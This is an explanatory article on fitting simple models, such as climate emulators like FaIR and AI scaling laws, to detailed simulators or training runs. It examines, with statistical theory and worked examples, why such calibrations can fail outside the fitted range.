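# Simplified models fitted to detailed simulators or training runs: do their calibrations hold outside the fitted range?

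## Fitting a simple model to a detailed one

Many computer models, such as climate simulators, take too much computation to run for every case that interests their users. Large AI training runs pose the same difficulty, because the surest way to learn how well a design performs is to train it at full size. Researchers in both fields therefore run the detailed model (the simulator or training run) a few times, tune a simple model until it reproduces the results, and use the simple model for the remaining cases. The simple model has few parameters and runs quickly. Simple models are also commonly called "surrogates", and climate scientists and statisticians usually call them "emulators".

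The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP, 2026), through which climate modelling centres coordinate their experiments, puts the cost of one of the most ambitious current configurations, a kilometre-scale model of the Earth, at roughly €25,000 per simulated year, or about €2.5 million per century. Coarser models cost less, but users want many runs from them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, had over 1,800 emission scenarios to consider in its sixth report. *fair-calibrate v1.4.1* (Smith, Cummins and colleagues, 2024) describes this task as impossible for full climate models. Simulations also lag behind the scenarios they are based on. *Score-based generative emulation* (2025) gives the example of CMIP's seventh phase, whose scenarios were due in 2025, with the matching simulations expected only a few years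 later.

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other work. Small experiments are attractive because smaller networks take far less compute to train. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) calculate that one training run of a network with a billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) takes as much compute as 65,536 runs at 4 million parameters, if the training data grow in proportion to the network.

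### The steps of a calibration

Calibration means choosing a simple model's parameters so that its output matches given data. *An Introduction to the Calibration of Computer Models* (Wilkinson and Lanyon, 2023) describes how to calibrate simulators to real observations, and the procedure is the same when the data come from another model.

The modeller starts with a function f(x, θ). The conditions of a case are x, such as a path of emissions, or the size of a network and the amount of its training data, and θ is the few numbers still unknown. For example, the temperature component of FaIR, a simple climate model that the IPCC has used, is an energy balance model that tracks heat entering and leaving three stacked layers of ocean. In the calibration by Smith and colleagues, θ has eleven entries, including the heat capacity of each layer and the strength of the climate's feedback on warming.

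The modeller must next choose which output to match. A detailed climate model simulates weather across the whole globe, but tiny differences in its starting state soon lead to different weather. *A theoretical framework to understand sources of error* (Womack, Flierl and colleagues, 2026) explains that emulators therefore aim to reproduce averages and other statistics. Smith and colleagues matched two series, the global mean surface temperature and the difference between the energy reaching the planet and the energy leaving it. For a training run, the usual target is the final loss, the average prediction error that training reduces. A well-chosen summary can also protect against faults in the simple model. Wilkinson and Lanyon mention a model whose oscillations have the right period and height but are out of phase with the data. Matching the period and height may give more reliable parameters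 than matching the raw series, although it discards information that a correct model could use.

The next step is to gather the runs. For each of 49 climate models, Smith and colleagues used a 150-year experiment in which the carbon dioxide concentration jumps to four times its pre-industrial level and stays there. Training runs are more complicated because each network also has hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that the researcher fixes beforehand. The data point for each size is the best result anyone found at that size. Lourie and colleagues saw no regular relation between size and loss when they tried only 4 combinations of settings per size, but they obtained an accurate one with 256.

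A computer then searches for the θ with the lowest score. A common score is the sum of squared errors,

θ̂ = argmin over θ of Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ, θ))²

where yᵢ is the detailed model's output in run i and θ̂ is the chosen set of parameters. Smith and colleagues instead maximised the likelihood, the probability of the data given θ. Some methods keep every θ whose score falls below a tolerance, which leaves the modeller with a whole family of acceptable simple models.

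Last, the modeller checks the fit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends examining the residuals, the differences between the formula's predictions and the data. If they form a pattern rather than noise, the formula may be missing something, such as an effect of the data mixture. Smith and colleagues plotted their fitted model against all 49 climate models and found an excellent match in almost every case. However, the plots cover the same experiment used to fit the parameters, so they cannot show how the model behaves under other conditions.

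### Three kinds of simple model

A simple model's assumptions about unseen cases depend on how it works. *How Can Machine Learning Emulators Best Support Climate Science?* (Schmidt, Benson and colleagues, 2026) quotes the IPCC's definition of emulation, which covers any simpler approach that reproduces the behaviour of a complex, process-based model. Under this definition, emulators can be built in very different ways.

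A reduced physical model such as FaIR keeps the main mechanisms and drops the detail. *Review of climate simulation by Simple Climate Models* (Romero-Prieto, Mathison and Smith, 2026) describes a chain of calculation that most of these models share, in which emissions determine concentrations, concentrations determine the disturbance to the planet's energy balance (the radiative forcing), and the forcing determines temperature. Most use global, annual averages. According to Smith and colleagues, they can simulate tens to thousands of years per second, whereas the speed of full climate models is measured in simulated years per day. Applying a reduced model to new cases assumes that the same mechanisms still operate, with constants that stay the same or vary in a prescribed way. Parts of this assumption, such as the conservation of heat, are very safe, but a fixed feedback strength is much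 less safe.

A statistical emulator learns the relation between inputs and outputs from examples, with little or no physics written into it. *Stochastic Emulation of a Fully Coupled Preindustrial E3SMv3 Simulation* (2026), by Elynn Wu and colleagues, describes one that joins atmosphere and ocean. It runs about 40 times faster than the original simulator, and on a single graphics processor rather than thousands of processor cores. It closely reproduces long-term behaviour, including El Niño, the recurring warming of the tropical Pacific, but does poorly on the rarest and most extreme rainfall. Using such an emulator on new cases assumes that they resemble its examples. Here the examples come from a simulation of the climate before industrialisation, so a much warmer world would be a new kind of case. Romero-Prieto and colleagues point out that the border between physical and statistical models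 is not always sharp, because some simple climate models contain response functions that one could equally well regard as statistical.

The remaining kind is a fitted formula or trend line, which a modeller chooses mainly because its shape suits the data. Examples include scaling laws, which give a network's loss from its size, training data or compute, and trends over time in measures such as the time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human time) that an AI system completes with a stated probability. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. Over three more years, the central rate would multiply compute by 125, and the two ends of the interval by 64 and 216. That range reflects uncertainty about the past rate but not the possibility that the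 rate will change. Epoch AI also projected that the largest training runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027 if the trend in costs continues. Every forecast from a trend line depends on the same condition. Because the data are historical, a modeller can't do an extra run to test the trend line and can only wait to see whether the forecast is right.

### The dimensions of the fitted range

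The fitted range is the set of conditions that the calibration data cover. A prediction is an interpolation if it falls within this range and an extrapolation otherwise. In practice the range has several dimensions, each with its own interval, such as 0 to 4 °C of warming or 4 million to 34 million network parameters. A case can lie well inside the range on one dimension and outside it on another.

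Pattern scaling, a popular statistical emulator, estimates local climate change by multiplying global mean warming by a fixed factor for each place. Womack and colleagues tested it on simulations from a single climate model. They fitted the factors to the historical period and a very high emissions scenario, then used them to predict the climate in 2100 under a low emissions scenario. Temperatures in the low scenario were within the fitted range, but the predictions had errors over northern North America. Forcing had risen and then fallen, a pattern absent from the fitting data, and slow parts of the climate were still responding to the earlier rise. A change in the mix of causes also produced errors. Factors fitted to the historical period alone were wrong over India and Southeast Asia by 2050 because the emulator had no input for local aerosols, airborne particles that cool some regions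 far more than others.

Climate modellers now design experiments to separate these dimensions. *Reduced Complexity Model Intercomparison Project phase 3* (Romero-Prieto, Sandstad and colleagues, 2026) sets out a protocol that includes several routes to the same total emissions of 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon. In one, emissions stay at 10 billion tonnes a year for a century and then stop. In another, they rise and fall along a bell curve. A simple model that is accurate for one route may fail on the other, and comparing only the totals would not reveal this. A further experiment raises the carbon dioxide concentration by 1% a year until it has quadrupled, then brings it back down along the same path. Every concentration on the way down has already occurred on the way up, so any new error must come from the direction of change and the earlier history.

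*From Approximation to Emergence* says that the data mixture, the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the network during training), the architecture and the tokenizer (which cuts text into units) all matter in a training run, alongside size. A fitted law summarises results under one combination of them. Even a carefully designed test can have narrow coverage. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) calibrated its law on 66 points, from six smaller model sizes with eleven data mixtures each, and tested it on one larger size. This measures extrapolation in size with the set of mixtures held fixed. An unfamiliar kind of data or another optimiser would need a separate test.

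### In-sample error, held-out tests and structural error

In-sample error is the error on the data used for calibration. It can be misleadingly small when a flexible model over-fits, meaning that it fits the noise in the data as well as the signal. In another example from Womack and colleagues, a version of pattern scaling with a high-order polynomial had fitted the natural fluctuations in the historical simulation, and gave wrong results for as early as 2020.

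The usual remedy is to measure the held-out error, which is the error on data that the calibration did not use. Its meaning depends on which data the modeller sets aside. Withholding a random selection of the available runs mostly tests interpolation. To test extrapolation, the modeller has to withhold runs at the edge of the range, such as the largest networks. Lourie and colleagues fitted their scaling law to networks of 4 to 34 million parameters, used networks of 67 and 134 million for validation, and kept 268 million for the final test. The last size is about eight times the largest in the fit and, by their estimate, takes about 64 times the compute. The law was still accurate at that size. They were much less confident about extrapolating farther, since laws fitted to separate samples of runs agreed near the data but diverged at larger scales, mainly because each sample implied a different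 minimum loss.

One can also split the data by date. *MCMC Informed Neural Emulators for Uncertainty Quantification in Dynamical Systems* (2026) calibrates an earlier version of FaIR, with 20 parameters, on data up to 2005 and predicts from there. Later observations can then test the predictions, but only for conditions that have occurred.

Structural error is error that no choice of parameters can remove, because the simple model has the wrong form. Sometimes it shows in the fit. FaIR gives nitrous oxide a single atmospheric lifetime, and Smith and colleagues note that no single lifetime accurately reproduces the estimated concentrations between 1850 and 1950. Faulty emission estimates might explain part of that gap. In other cases the error isn't visible in the calibration data. Pattern scaling works well while forcing grows steadily, as it roughly does in several standard climate experiments.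 Womack and colleagues show mathematically that it settles at the wrong temperature once the forcing levels off, and that it fails where the climate responds slowly compared with changes in the forcing. More data from the period of steady growth would make the fitted factors more precise but would not remove either error.

### The detailed model and the world

A simple model can pass every test against its detailed model and still be inaccurate about the world, because those tests don't measure how well the detailed model matches reality. Schmidt and colleagues observe that when a surrogate reproduces a climate model's behaviour, it also reproduces the model's biases.

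FaIR is fitted to 49 climate models from CMIP's sixth phase. Several models from that phase predict long-run warming from doubled carbon dioxide outside the range that the IPCC considers very likely, and many reconstruct past temperatures poorly. Smith and colleagues therefore treat these fits as a starting point. They draw 1.6 million parameter sets from distributions based on the fits or on ranges assessed by the IPCC, run FaIR with each set, and keep a smaller group that agrees with observed warming, ocean heat and other evidence.

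How well a simple model agrees with the real world also depends on which historical record is used. Smith and colleagues produced two calibrations from different estimates of historical emissions. Methane's lifetime in 1750 was 10.0 years in the first and 16.8 years in the second, which is much longer than full climate models typically give. The second set of estimates contained a smaller rise in methane emissions, so the gas had to persist longer to reach the observed concentrations. The two calibrations satisfied similar climate constraints but could give very different projections for the same scenario. A match with observations can also hide errors that cancel each other, which is one reason Romero-Prieto and colleagues want their new protocol to examine the carbon cycle and other components as well as global temperature.

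The second question is different for AI training. A training run is itself the real system, so a formula that correctly predicts its loss has predicted the real quantity. But people usually want a system that can do useful things, rather than a low loss for its own sake. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that networks with equal loss have similar abilities when trained on the same data, and they warn that changing the data breaks this link. A developer who switches to a new data mixture may therefore predict the larger network's loss accurately and still not know what the network will be able to do.

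## Why a close fit can mislead outside its range: the statistical theory

Structural error is easiest to study in an example where the analyst knows the truth and the algebra is short. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about physical parameters*, chose an imaginary machine that turns effort into work. In the ideal case the work y is proportional to the effort x, so y = βx, and the parameter β is the rate at which effort becomes work. Friction and similar losses make the actual machine less efficient as the effort rises, and its output is

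ζ(x) = 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x)

The losses vanish as x approaches zero, so β has a true value of 0.65, the slope of the curve at the origin. The losses are about 5% of the ideal output at x = 1 and about 17% at x = 4. The straight line is the simple model, and the curve stands in for the detailed model.

### A slope that depends on the range

O'Hagan (2014), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, fitted the line to observations of the machine by ordinary regression. With unlimited data spread evenly over the range, the fitted slope is 0.605 for x between 0.1 and 2, 0.565 for x between 0.1 and 4, and 0.529 for x between 2 and 6. The least-squares formula for a line through the origin explains the differences:

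β̂ = ∫ x ζ(x) dx / ∫ x² dx

This is an average of the machine's efficiency, ζ(x)/x, weighted by x². The efficiency falls from 0.65 near the origin to 0.54 at x = 4 and 0.50 at x = 6, so the average depends on the range and is always below 0.65.

Collecting more data doesn't help. From 11 observations between 0.1 and 4, O'Hagan obtained a slope of 0.562 with a standard deviation of 0.029, about three standard deviations from the true value. From 91 observations, the slope was 0.571 with a standard deviation of 0.012, between six and seven standard deviations from the true value. The extra data reduced the noise but not the structural error, so an analyst who trusted the line would have become more confident in a wrong slope. Between 0.1 and 2, a smaller sample did better by chance, with 31 observations giving 0.656 and 91 giving 0.611.

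The dependence on the range offers a way to detect the problem. Wilkinson and Lanyon note that calibrating a model of the wrong form to different datasets can give incompatible parameter values. O'Hagan's results suggest that this check may need many observations. With 11 observations in each range, the slopes for the lowest and highest ranges were 0.549 and 0.533, a difference well within the noise. With 91 observations, they were 0.611 and 0.528, nearly four standard deviations apart.

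### Carrying the line beyond its data

Suppose an engineer fits a line with slope 0.565 to data on x up to 4. Within that range the line stays within 0.1 of the true output, which many users would call a good fit. At x = 6 the line predicts 3.39 when the true output is 3.0, and at x = 20 it predicts 11.3 when the true output is 6.5. The line rises without limit, but the machine's output can never exceed 13, however much effort is put in.

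Replacing the fitted slope with the true value of 0.65 makes the predictions even less accurate, giving 3.9 at x = 6 and 13 at x = 20. The fitted slope is too low because it partly compensates for the missing friction, and correcting it removes that compensation without adding the friction. The line with the true slope is more accurate than the fitted line only below about x = 1.4.

O'Hagan's other example uses a two-parameter model to predict an object's peak temperature and when it occurs. An object in a hot medium warms up, then cools as the medium cools. The model for its temperature at time t is θ₁t·exp(−θ₂t), where θ₁ is the initial heating rate and θ₂ controls the cooling. The actual temperature follows 10t(1 + t²/10)^(−1.5), which peaks at 12.2 when t = 2.24. Calibrated on 91 observations from t = 0.1 to 1, the model predicted a peak of 19.4 (standard deviation 1.55) at t = 5.0 (standard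 deviation 0.47). The true values were about five and six standard deviations from these predictions, respectively.

Fitting to observations from t = 0.4 to 4, which include the peak, gave a predicted peak height of 11.85 and a time of 2.52. These were much closer to the true values, but the standard deviations had also shrunk, and the true values were still well outside them. The peak predictions improved even though one of the physical parameters became less accurate. The wider range moved θ₂ from 0.159 to 0.401, near its true value of 0.413, but moved θ₁ from 10.6 to 12.8, farther from its true value of 10.

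### Adding a term for model discrepancy

Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed including the model's own error in the calibration as an unknown function. For the machine, their approach gives

zᵢ = βxᵢ + δ(xᵢ) + εᵢ

where zᵢ is an observation, εᵢ is measurement noise and δ(x) is the model discrepancy, the difference between the actual output and the line at effort x. Ordinary regression is the special case in which δ is zero everywhere. Kennedy and O'Hagan claimed two improvements over ordinary fitting. Their predictions allow for all sources of uncertainty, including what remains about the parameters, and they try to correct the errors that persist even at the best-fitting parameter values. One of their test cases used data from a release of nuclear radiation at Tomsk.

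The analyst now has to estimate a whole function from a limited number of points. The usual tool is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Under it, the values of the function at any finite set of points have a joint normal distribution. A formula called the kernel sets how strongly the values at two points are related. Yuchi, Grosskopf and colleagues (2026), in *Discrepancy Modeling with Intermediate Variables*, give one of the most popular kernels, which for a single input is

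k(x, x′) = α exp(−(x − x′)² / ρ²)

Here α sets the typical size of the discrepancy and ρ, the correlation length, sets how quickly it can change. The discrepancies at two points are almost the same if the points are much closer together than ρ, and nearly unrelated if they are much farther apart. The process usually has a mean of zero, so before any data are used, positive and negative discrepancies are equally likely. *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* (2017) also uses a zero mean, and attributes the popularity of Gaussian processes to the smooth curves that a suitable kernel produces and to the fairly small amount of computation they need.

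Adding this term makes predictions inside the range accurate. At x = 1.5, the line with slope 0.565 gives 0.848, but the true output is 0.907. Observations on both sides of that point show that the line is about 0.06 too low, and the Gaussian process adds the missing amount. O'Hagan found that predictions at x = 1.5 kept improving as the number of observations grew, which cannot happen in ordinary regression with the wrong line.

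The same kernel makes the correction fade away from the data. If one precise observation shows a discrepancy of d at x₁, and the slope is held fixed, the best estimate at another point x is

d · exp(−(x − x₁)² / ρ²)

One correlation length from a single observation, 37% of the correction remains. At two correlation lengths 2% remains, and at three almost nothing. With many observations, the estimated correction is a weighted sum of such terms, so it also returns to zero beyond the edge of the data, and the prediction is then the line alone. The uncertainty contributed by δ levels off at a size set by α, but the true discrepancy from a line with slope 0.565 grows from −0.39 at x = 6 to −4.8 at x = 20.

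O'Hagan's predictions at x = 6, from data between 0 and 4, were still acceptable, but they got worse at larger x, and more data from the same range did not help. The prediction intervals were wide but could still be too narrow. They improve on the intervals from ordinary regression, which are narrow even where the predictions are unreliable, but they do not provide a method of extrapolation.

### Why the data cannot separate parameter and discrepancy

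Another weakness of Kennedy and O'Hagan's formula is that observations alone cannot determine the parameter β. For any value of β, the function δ(x) = ζ(x) − βx makes the model match the machine perfectly. At x = 4, a slope of 0.565 with a discrepancy of −0.09 gives 2.17, and so does a slope of 0.65 with a discrepancy of −0.43. Even unlimited observations would determine only the sum of βx and δ(x), not either part. Statisticians call such a model non-identifiable. A similar ambiguity arises when parameters can offset one another, as some do in simple climate models and as the minimum loss can in a scaling law.

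When the data do not decide, the prior does, meaning the assumptions that the analyst made about β and δ before seeing the data. A zero-mean Gaussian process is a poor description of friction. With the true slope, the machine's discrepancy is

δ(x) = −0.0325x² / (1 + 0.05x)

which is negative everywhere and grows with x. O'Hagan reports that adding the Gaussian process made the range of plausible slopes much wider, and that more data no longer made the result worse, but the range still missed 0.65. Yang Li and Xiong (2022), in *Physical Parameter Calibration*, give the average estimates as 0.535 from 31 observations and 0.533 from 61. These are farther from the truth than the 0.566 that a least-squares fit gives on the same range. Wilkinson and Lanyon offer a rule of thumb that fits this pattern: a discrepancy term can correct a model's predictions, but correcting the estimates of its parameters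 is much harder.

### Using what is known about friction

Someone who understands the machine knows more than the zero-mean prior expresses. Losses are absent at zero effort and increase after that. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan put this knowledge into the Gaussian process as four conditions:

δ(0) = 0, δ′(0) = 0, δ′(0.5) < 0 and δ′(1.5) < 0

where δ′ is the slope of the discrepancy. The condition δ′(0) = 0 does much of the work. It forces β to equal the slope of the actual output at the origin, which is 0.65, so that observations at low effort now carry information about β alone. The average estimate rose to 0.641 with 31 observations and was 0.638 with 61. Yang Li and Xiong object that such conditions on derivatives are strong and that an analyst will often find them difficult to obtain.

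The four conditions improve the estimate of the parameter far more than they can improve predictions far outside the fitted range. For example, the curve 0.65x − 0.028x² has the correct initial slope, and its discrepancy from the ideal line satisfies all four conditions. Between x = 0 and x = 4 it stays within 0.015 of the machine's true output, which is close to the noise of 0.01 in Yang Li and Xiong's simulated observations. At x = 6 it gives 2.9, close to the true 3.0, but at x = 20 it gives 1.8 instead of 6.5. To choose between the two curves at x = 20, an analyst needs to know how friction behaves at high effort. Knowing that the losses keep increasing is not enough, because it implies only that the output at x = 20 is below about 12.6, which is true of both curves.

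O'Hagan draws the same distinction. Learning a physical parameter requires good prior knowledge of the discrepancy within the range of the data. Extrapolation also requires good knowledge of the discrepancy outside that range, which O'Hagan calls "seriously challenging".

### Defining the parameter by its fit

Later methods mostly try to restore identifiability with less detailed knowledge. In 2015 Tuo and Wu proposed L2 calibration, which defines the "true" parameter as the one that brings the model closest to reality over the fitted range Ω:

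θ* = argmin over θ of ∫ over Ω of (ζ(x) − f(x, θ))² dx

There is normally one such value, and it can be found with enough data. Yang Li and Xiong call this definition perfect for a tuning parameter, which has no physical meaning and exists only to improve the fit. It is less suitable for a physical constant. For the machine, θ* is 0.566 when x is between 0.2 and 4. A different range would give a different θ*, as in O'Hagan's regressions, and each would be "true" by definition. L2 calibration can be done without knowing the discrepancy, but it gives no guarantee about conditions outside Ω.

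Plumlee's 2017 method keeps Kennedy and O'Hagan's Gaussian process but makes the discrepancy orthogonal to the model's gradient, the rate at which the model's output changes with the parameter. This is meant to stop the discrepancy from reproducing the effect of a change in the parameter. *Representing Model Discrepancy in Bound-to-Bound Data Collaboration* (2019) lists this method, along with Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan's constraints, among efforts to separate parameters from discrepancy and to predict better under new conditions.

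The machine shows what orthogonality assumes. The output βx changes with β at the rate x, so the condition is

∫ x δ(x) dx = 0

Substituting δ(x) = ζ(x) − βx and solving for β gives the least-squares formula again, so β is still 0.566. The method therefore has the same target as L2 calibration here. Its assumption is false for this machine because friction resembles a lower slope. Both reduce the output at every x, and by more at larger x. An analyst who wants the physical value needs some reason to believe that the effect of the missing process varies with x differently from the effect of the parameter.

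### Fixing the average discrepancy

Yang Li and Xiong separate two sources of error. Their discrepancy decomposition is

δ(x, θ) = a(x) + b(x)(θ − θ₀)

where θ₀ is the physical parameter's true value. The intrinsic discrepancy a(x) comes from simplifications in the model and remains when the parameter is correct. The other term comes from using a wrong parameter and disappears when θ = θ₀. To make θ₀ identifiable, the analyst has to state in advance what a(x) adds up to over some region, with one region for each parameter. A wrong parameter must also shift these totals, since otherwise they would carry no information about it.

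The stated total matters a great deal. If c is the assumed integral of a(x) over the machine's range from 0.2 to 4, the formula for the slope reduces to

β = 0.574 − c / 7.98

The default, c = 0, gives 0.574, while the correct value, c = −0.6035, gives 0.650. For this machine, choosing c effectively sets the slope, and no amount of data can correct a wrong choice. The table shows Yang Li and Xiong's comparison for the range 0.2 to 4. The L2 value is exact, and the others are averages over simulated samples of 31 observations.

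| Method | What the analyst assumes about the discrepancy | Slope (true value 0.650) |
|---|---|---|
| L2 calibration | Nothing; the best fit over the range defines the slope | 0.566 |
| Kennedy and O'Hagan, basic version | Smooth, with a mean of zero | 0.535 |
| Kennedy and O'Hagan, with constraints | Zero and flat at the origin, falling at x = 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.641 |
| Decomposition, default | Averages zero over the whole range | 0.574 |
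| Decomposition, low effort only | Averages zero between x = 0.2 and 1 | 0.629 |
| Decomposition, exact total | Integral over the range is −0.6035 | 0.650 |

The version limited to low effort is the most practical of these because it requires only the rough knowledge that the model is more accurate where friction is small. Another example is a model of a falling ball that ignores air resistance, where the true gravitational acceleration is 10. L2 calibration over the first second gives 7.41, and the decomposition with a zero average gives 7.76. If the analyst assumes a zero average only during the first half second, when the ball is slower and resistance is weaker, the estimate rises to 8.94. Recovering exactly 10 again requires the exact average.

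### A test at high temperatures

Jingyi Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, extended the decomposition and tested it on extrapolation. The earlier formula is linear in θ − θ₀, so it can fail when the model responds to its parameters in a strongly curved way. The new version adds a remainder r(x, θ) for the curvature and treats all the unknown functions as Gaussian processes. It rests on three assumptions:

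- The analyst fixes the totals of a(x) over the chosen regions, as before, and the average effects of the parameters on those regions are distinct enough to tell the parameters apart.
- The remainder is zero at the true parameter value, and so is its rate of change with θ. This stops it from imitating the other two terms near that value.
- The remainder averages zero over each chosen region.

Jingyi Li and Xiong prove that these assumptions make the parameter identifiable. They predict a new case by adding the intrinsic discrepancy a(x) to the model's output at the estimated true parameter. The data provide little information about a(x) outside their range, so the quality of an extrapolation depends mainly on the parameter estimate and the form of the model.

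The practical test concerned mirrors for extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on computer chips. Heat causes the mirrors' thin layers of molybdenum, boron nitride and silicon to mix and reflect less light. A Chinese lithography company supplied 100 observations of reflectance after heating at 250 to 500 degrees for various times. The model is a short formula for diffusion between the layers. Its two unknown parameters describe how well the boron nitride blocks diffusion and how sensitive diffusion is to temperature. The formula omits several other processes, such as growing roughness and abrupt changes when stress is released.

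Jingyi Li and Xiong calibrated each method on samples heated to 400 degrees or less, then used it to predict the hotter samples. They also recorded how often the observations fell inside each method's 90% prediction intervals.

| Method | Root mean squared error in reflectance | Observations inside the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition with remainder | 0.0109 | 100% |
| Orthogonal discrepancy (Plumlee) | 0.0232 | 60% |
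| Decomposition without remainder | 0.0276 | 100% |
| Kennedy and O'Hagan | 0.0303 | 97.5% |
| Bayesian projected calibration, an L2 method | 0.1132 | 0% |

With both parameters in the middle of their allowed ranges and a heating time of 1, the diffusion formula predicts that reflectance falls from 0.58 at 400 degrees to 0.53 at 500. The best method's error is about a quarter of that fall, and the error of Kennedy and O'Hagan's method is nearly two thirds of it.

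Precise parameter estimates did not indicate accurate predictions. The orthogonal and L2 methods produced stable, concentrated estimates of the two parameters, but the orthogonal method's intervals missed 40% of the hot samples and the L2 method's missed all of them. Kennedy and O'Hagan's method left the parameters very uncertain, and its wide intervals contained almost every observation. Jingyi Li and Xiong suggest that the L2 method failed because its target differs from the physical parameter. That can't be the whole explanation, because the orthogonal method in principle has the same target, yet its error was only a fifth of the L2 method's.

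The mirror result is encouraging evidence that a calibrated model can extrapolate, here 100 degrees beyond a fitted range 150 degrees wide. But it comes from a single split of a single dataset, and the company's confidentiality rules required changes to the raw data before publication. Nobody knows the true values of the mirror parameters, so the accurate predictions support the estimates only indirectly.

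The small errors in the simulated examples, where the truth is known, are less convincing than they look. In one example, Jingyi Li and Xiong varied the assumed total of a(x), and the new method's estimate stayed close to the true value while the older decomposition's moved substantially. But in all their simulated examples the true parameter is the exact midpoint of the allowed range, so a method that merely pulled its estimates towards the middle would also have scored well. A fairer test would place the true value away from the midpoint. In all but one of the examples, the simulator's formula also contains a squared term centred on the true value, which is the shape the method assumes for its remainder.

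Jingyi Li and Xiong conclude that prediction outside the range depends mainly on recovering the physical parameter, rather than on fitting the data closely. Recovering the parameter helps only if the model still contains the processes that dominate under the new conditions, as the diffusion formula apparently did for hotter mirrors. It does not help with the simple machine at x = 20, where friction, which the model omits, takes over. The most important outside knowledge is therefore about the model's form, and none of the identifiability conditions provides it.

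### Changing what the discrepancy depends on

Another approach keeps the Gaussian process but changes its inputs. Yuchi and colleagues study the binding energies of atomic nuclei, the energies that hold them together. Their simulator calculates many physically meaningful intermediate quantities before its final answer. They let the discrepancy depend on a few of these quantities instead of only on the simulator's inputs, and they limit its overall size so that it cannot absorb effects that belong to the calibrated model. The method outperformed the baseline approaches in their nuclear application. They also report that earlier nuclear studies used intermediate quantities to obtain discrepancy models that extrapolated well.

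Using intermediate quantities could help because a nucleus whose inputs lie outside the fitted range may still have intermediate values inside it, which would turn an extrapolation into an interpolation. This depends on choosing quantities that govern the model's error, and Yuchi and colleagues recommend using physical knowledge to choose between candidates that perform similarly. They warn that a new case can also fall outside the range of the intermediate quantities, where a Gaussian process is again much less reliable.

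## Simple physical climate models tested against the models they imitate

Climate modellers can test extrapolation more thoroughly than was possible with the mirror data, because they can calibrate a simple model on one simulation and compare it with others from the same detailed model. Several teams have done this with the two-layer energy balance model. This model was the temperature component of FaIR in the IPCC's sixth report, and it has the same form as the temperature equations in DICE, an economic model of climate policy.

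### The two-layer energy balance model

The model treats the climate as two connected stores of heat. The upper layer represents the atmosphere, the land surface and the well-mixed top of the ocean, and the lower layer represents the deep ocean. Nayak, Armour and Battisti (2025), in *Evaluating Physical Climate Model Emulators for Global Warming Projections*, give its equations as

C dT/dt = F + λT − εγ(T − T₀)

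C₀ dT₀/dt = γ(T − T₀)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- T and T₀ are the warming of the upper and lower layers since pre-industrial times. T is the model's prediction for global surface temperature.
- C and C₀ are the heat capacities of the two layers. C₀ is much larger, so the deep ocean warms slowly.
- F is the effective radiative forcing, in watts per square metre. It leaves out any change in the energy balance that results from surface warming.
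- λ is the feedback parameter, the change in the energy balance for each degree of surface warming. It is negative because a warmer planet sends more heat to space. A value closer to zero means more eventual warming.
- γ sets how quickly heat passes from the upper layer to the lower one.
- ε is the efficacy of ocean heat uptake, a correction that lets the overall feedback change as the deep ocean warms.

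Adding the two equations gives the planet's energy imbalance N, the rate at which the whole system gains heat:

N = F + λT − (ε − 1)γ(T − T₀)

If ε equals 1, the heat lost to space depends only on the surface temperature. If ε is greater than 1, the planet loses extra heat for as long as the deep ocean is cooler than the surface, so the feedback looks strong at first and weakens as the deep ocean warms.

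### Calibration on a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide

Modellers usually calibrate these equations on the quadrupling experiment that Smith and colleagues used for FaIR. After the jump in carbon dioxide, the forcing is nearly constant, so the shape of the warming curve shows the model's response. In *The climate in climate economics*, Folini, Kübler and colleagues (2021) varied the parameters one at a time to find which part of the curve each one affects. The upper heat capacity C mainly affects the first 20 years. The exchange coefficient γ begins to matter after about four years and the deep ocean's heat capacity after about 20. The feedback parameter determines the final temperature.

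An earlier fit to the average of models from CMIP's fifth phase shows the typical result. It has C = 7.3 and C₀ = 106 (in watt-years per square metre per degree), γ = 0.73, λ = −1.06 and ε = 1. Quadrupling carbon dioxide produces a forcing of 6.9 watts per square metre, and the upper layer at first warms by almost 1 °C a year. Solving the equations gives a warming of 3.6 °C after 10 years, 4.0 °C after 20 and 5.0 °C after 150. The final warming is 6.5 °C, because at equilibrium the two layers have the same temperature and T = −F/λ.

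The solution combines a fast adjustment, with a time scale of about 4 years, and a slow one of about 250 years. A standard 150-year experiment therefore ends with 1.5 °C of warming still to come, so even the final temperature under constant forcing is partly an extrapolation.

### From the quadrupling experiment to the historical record

Jackson, Maycock and Andrews (2022), in *Errors in simple climate model emulations of past and future global temperature*, calibrated the two-layer model separately to eight CMIP6 climate models, using one run with quadrupled CO2 from each. They ran it with estimates of the forcing in each detailed model, so the test did not depend on converting emissions into concentrations or concentrations into forcing. For GFDL-ESM4, they had to use a related model's forcing.

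From 1915 to 2014, the two-layer model reproduced the warming and distinguished the more sensitive climate models from the less sensitive ones. Year-to-year fluctuations that no such model could reproduce contributed about 0.07 °C to the root-mean-square error. The rest of the error varied widely. Errors were large in 1925–1950 and again after 2000 for the British model HadGEM3-GC31-LL, and in 1950–1975 for the Norwegian model NorESM2-LM. For the French model IPSL-CM6A-LR, the two-layer model was too warm throughout the period.

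The quality of the original fit predicted these errors poorly. The emulator matched GFDL-ESM4 closely in the quadrupling experiment but not over the historical period, although the borrowed forcing probably explains some of the difference. It matched another French model, CNRM-CM6-1, rather poorly after the quadrupling but closely over the historical period. The errors were not strongly correlated with the parameter values either. Jackson and colleagues concluded that one cannot know in advance which detailed models the emulator will reproduce well.

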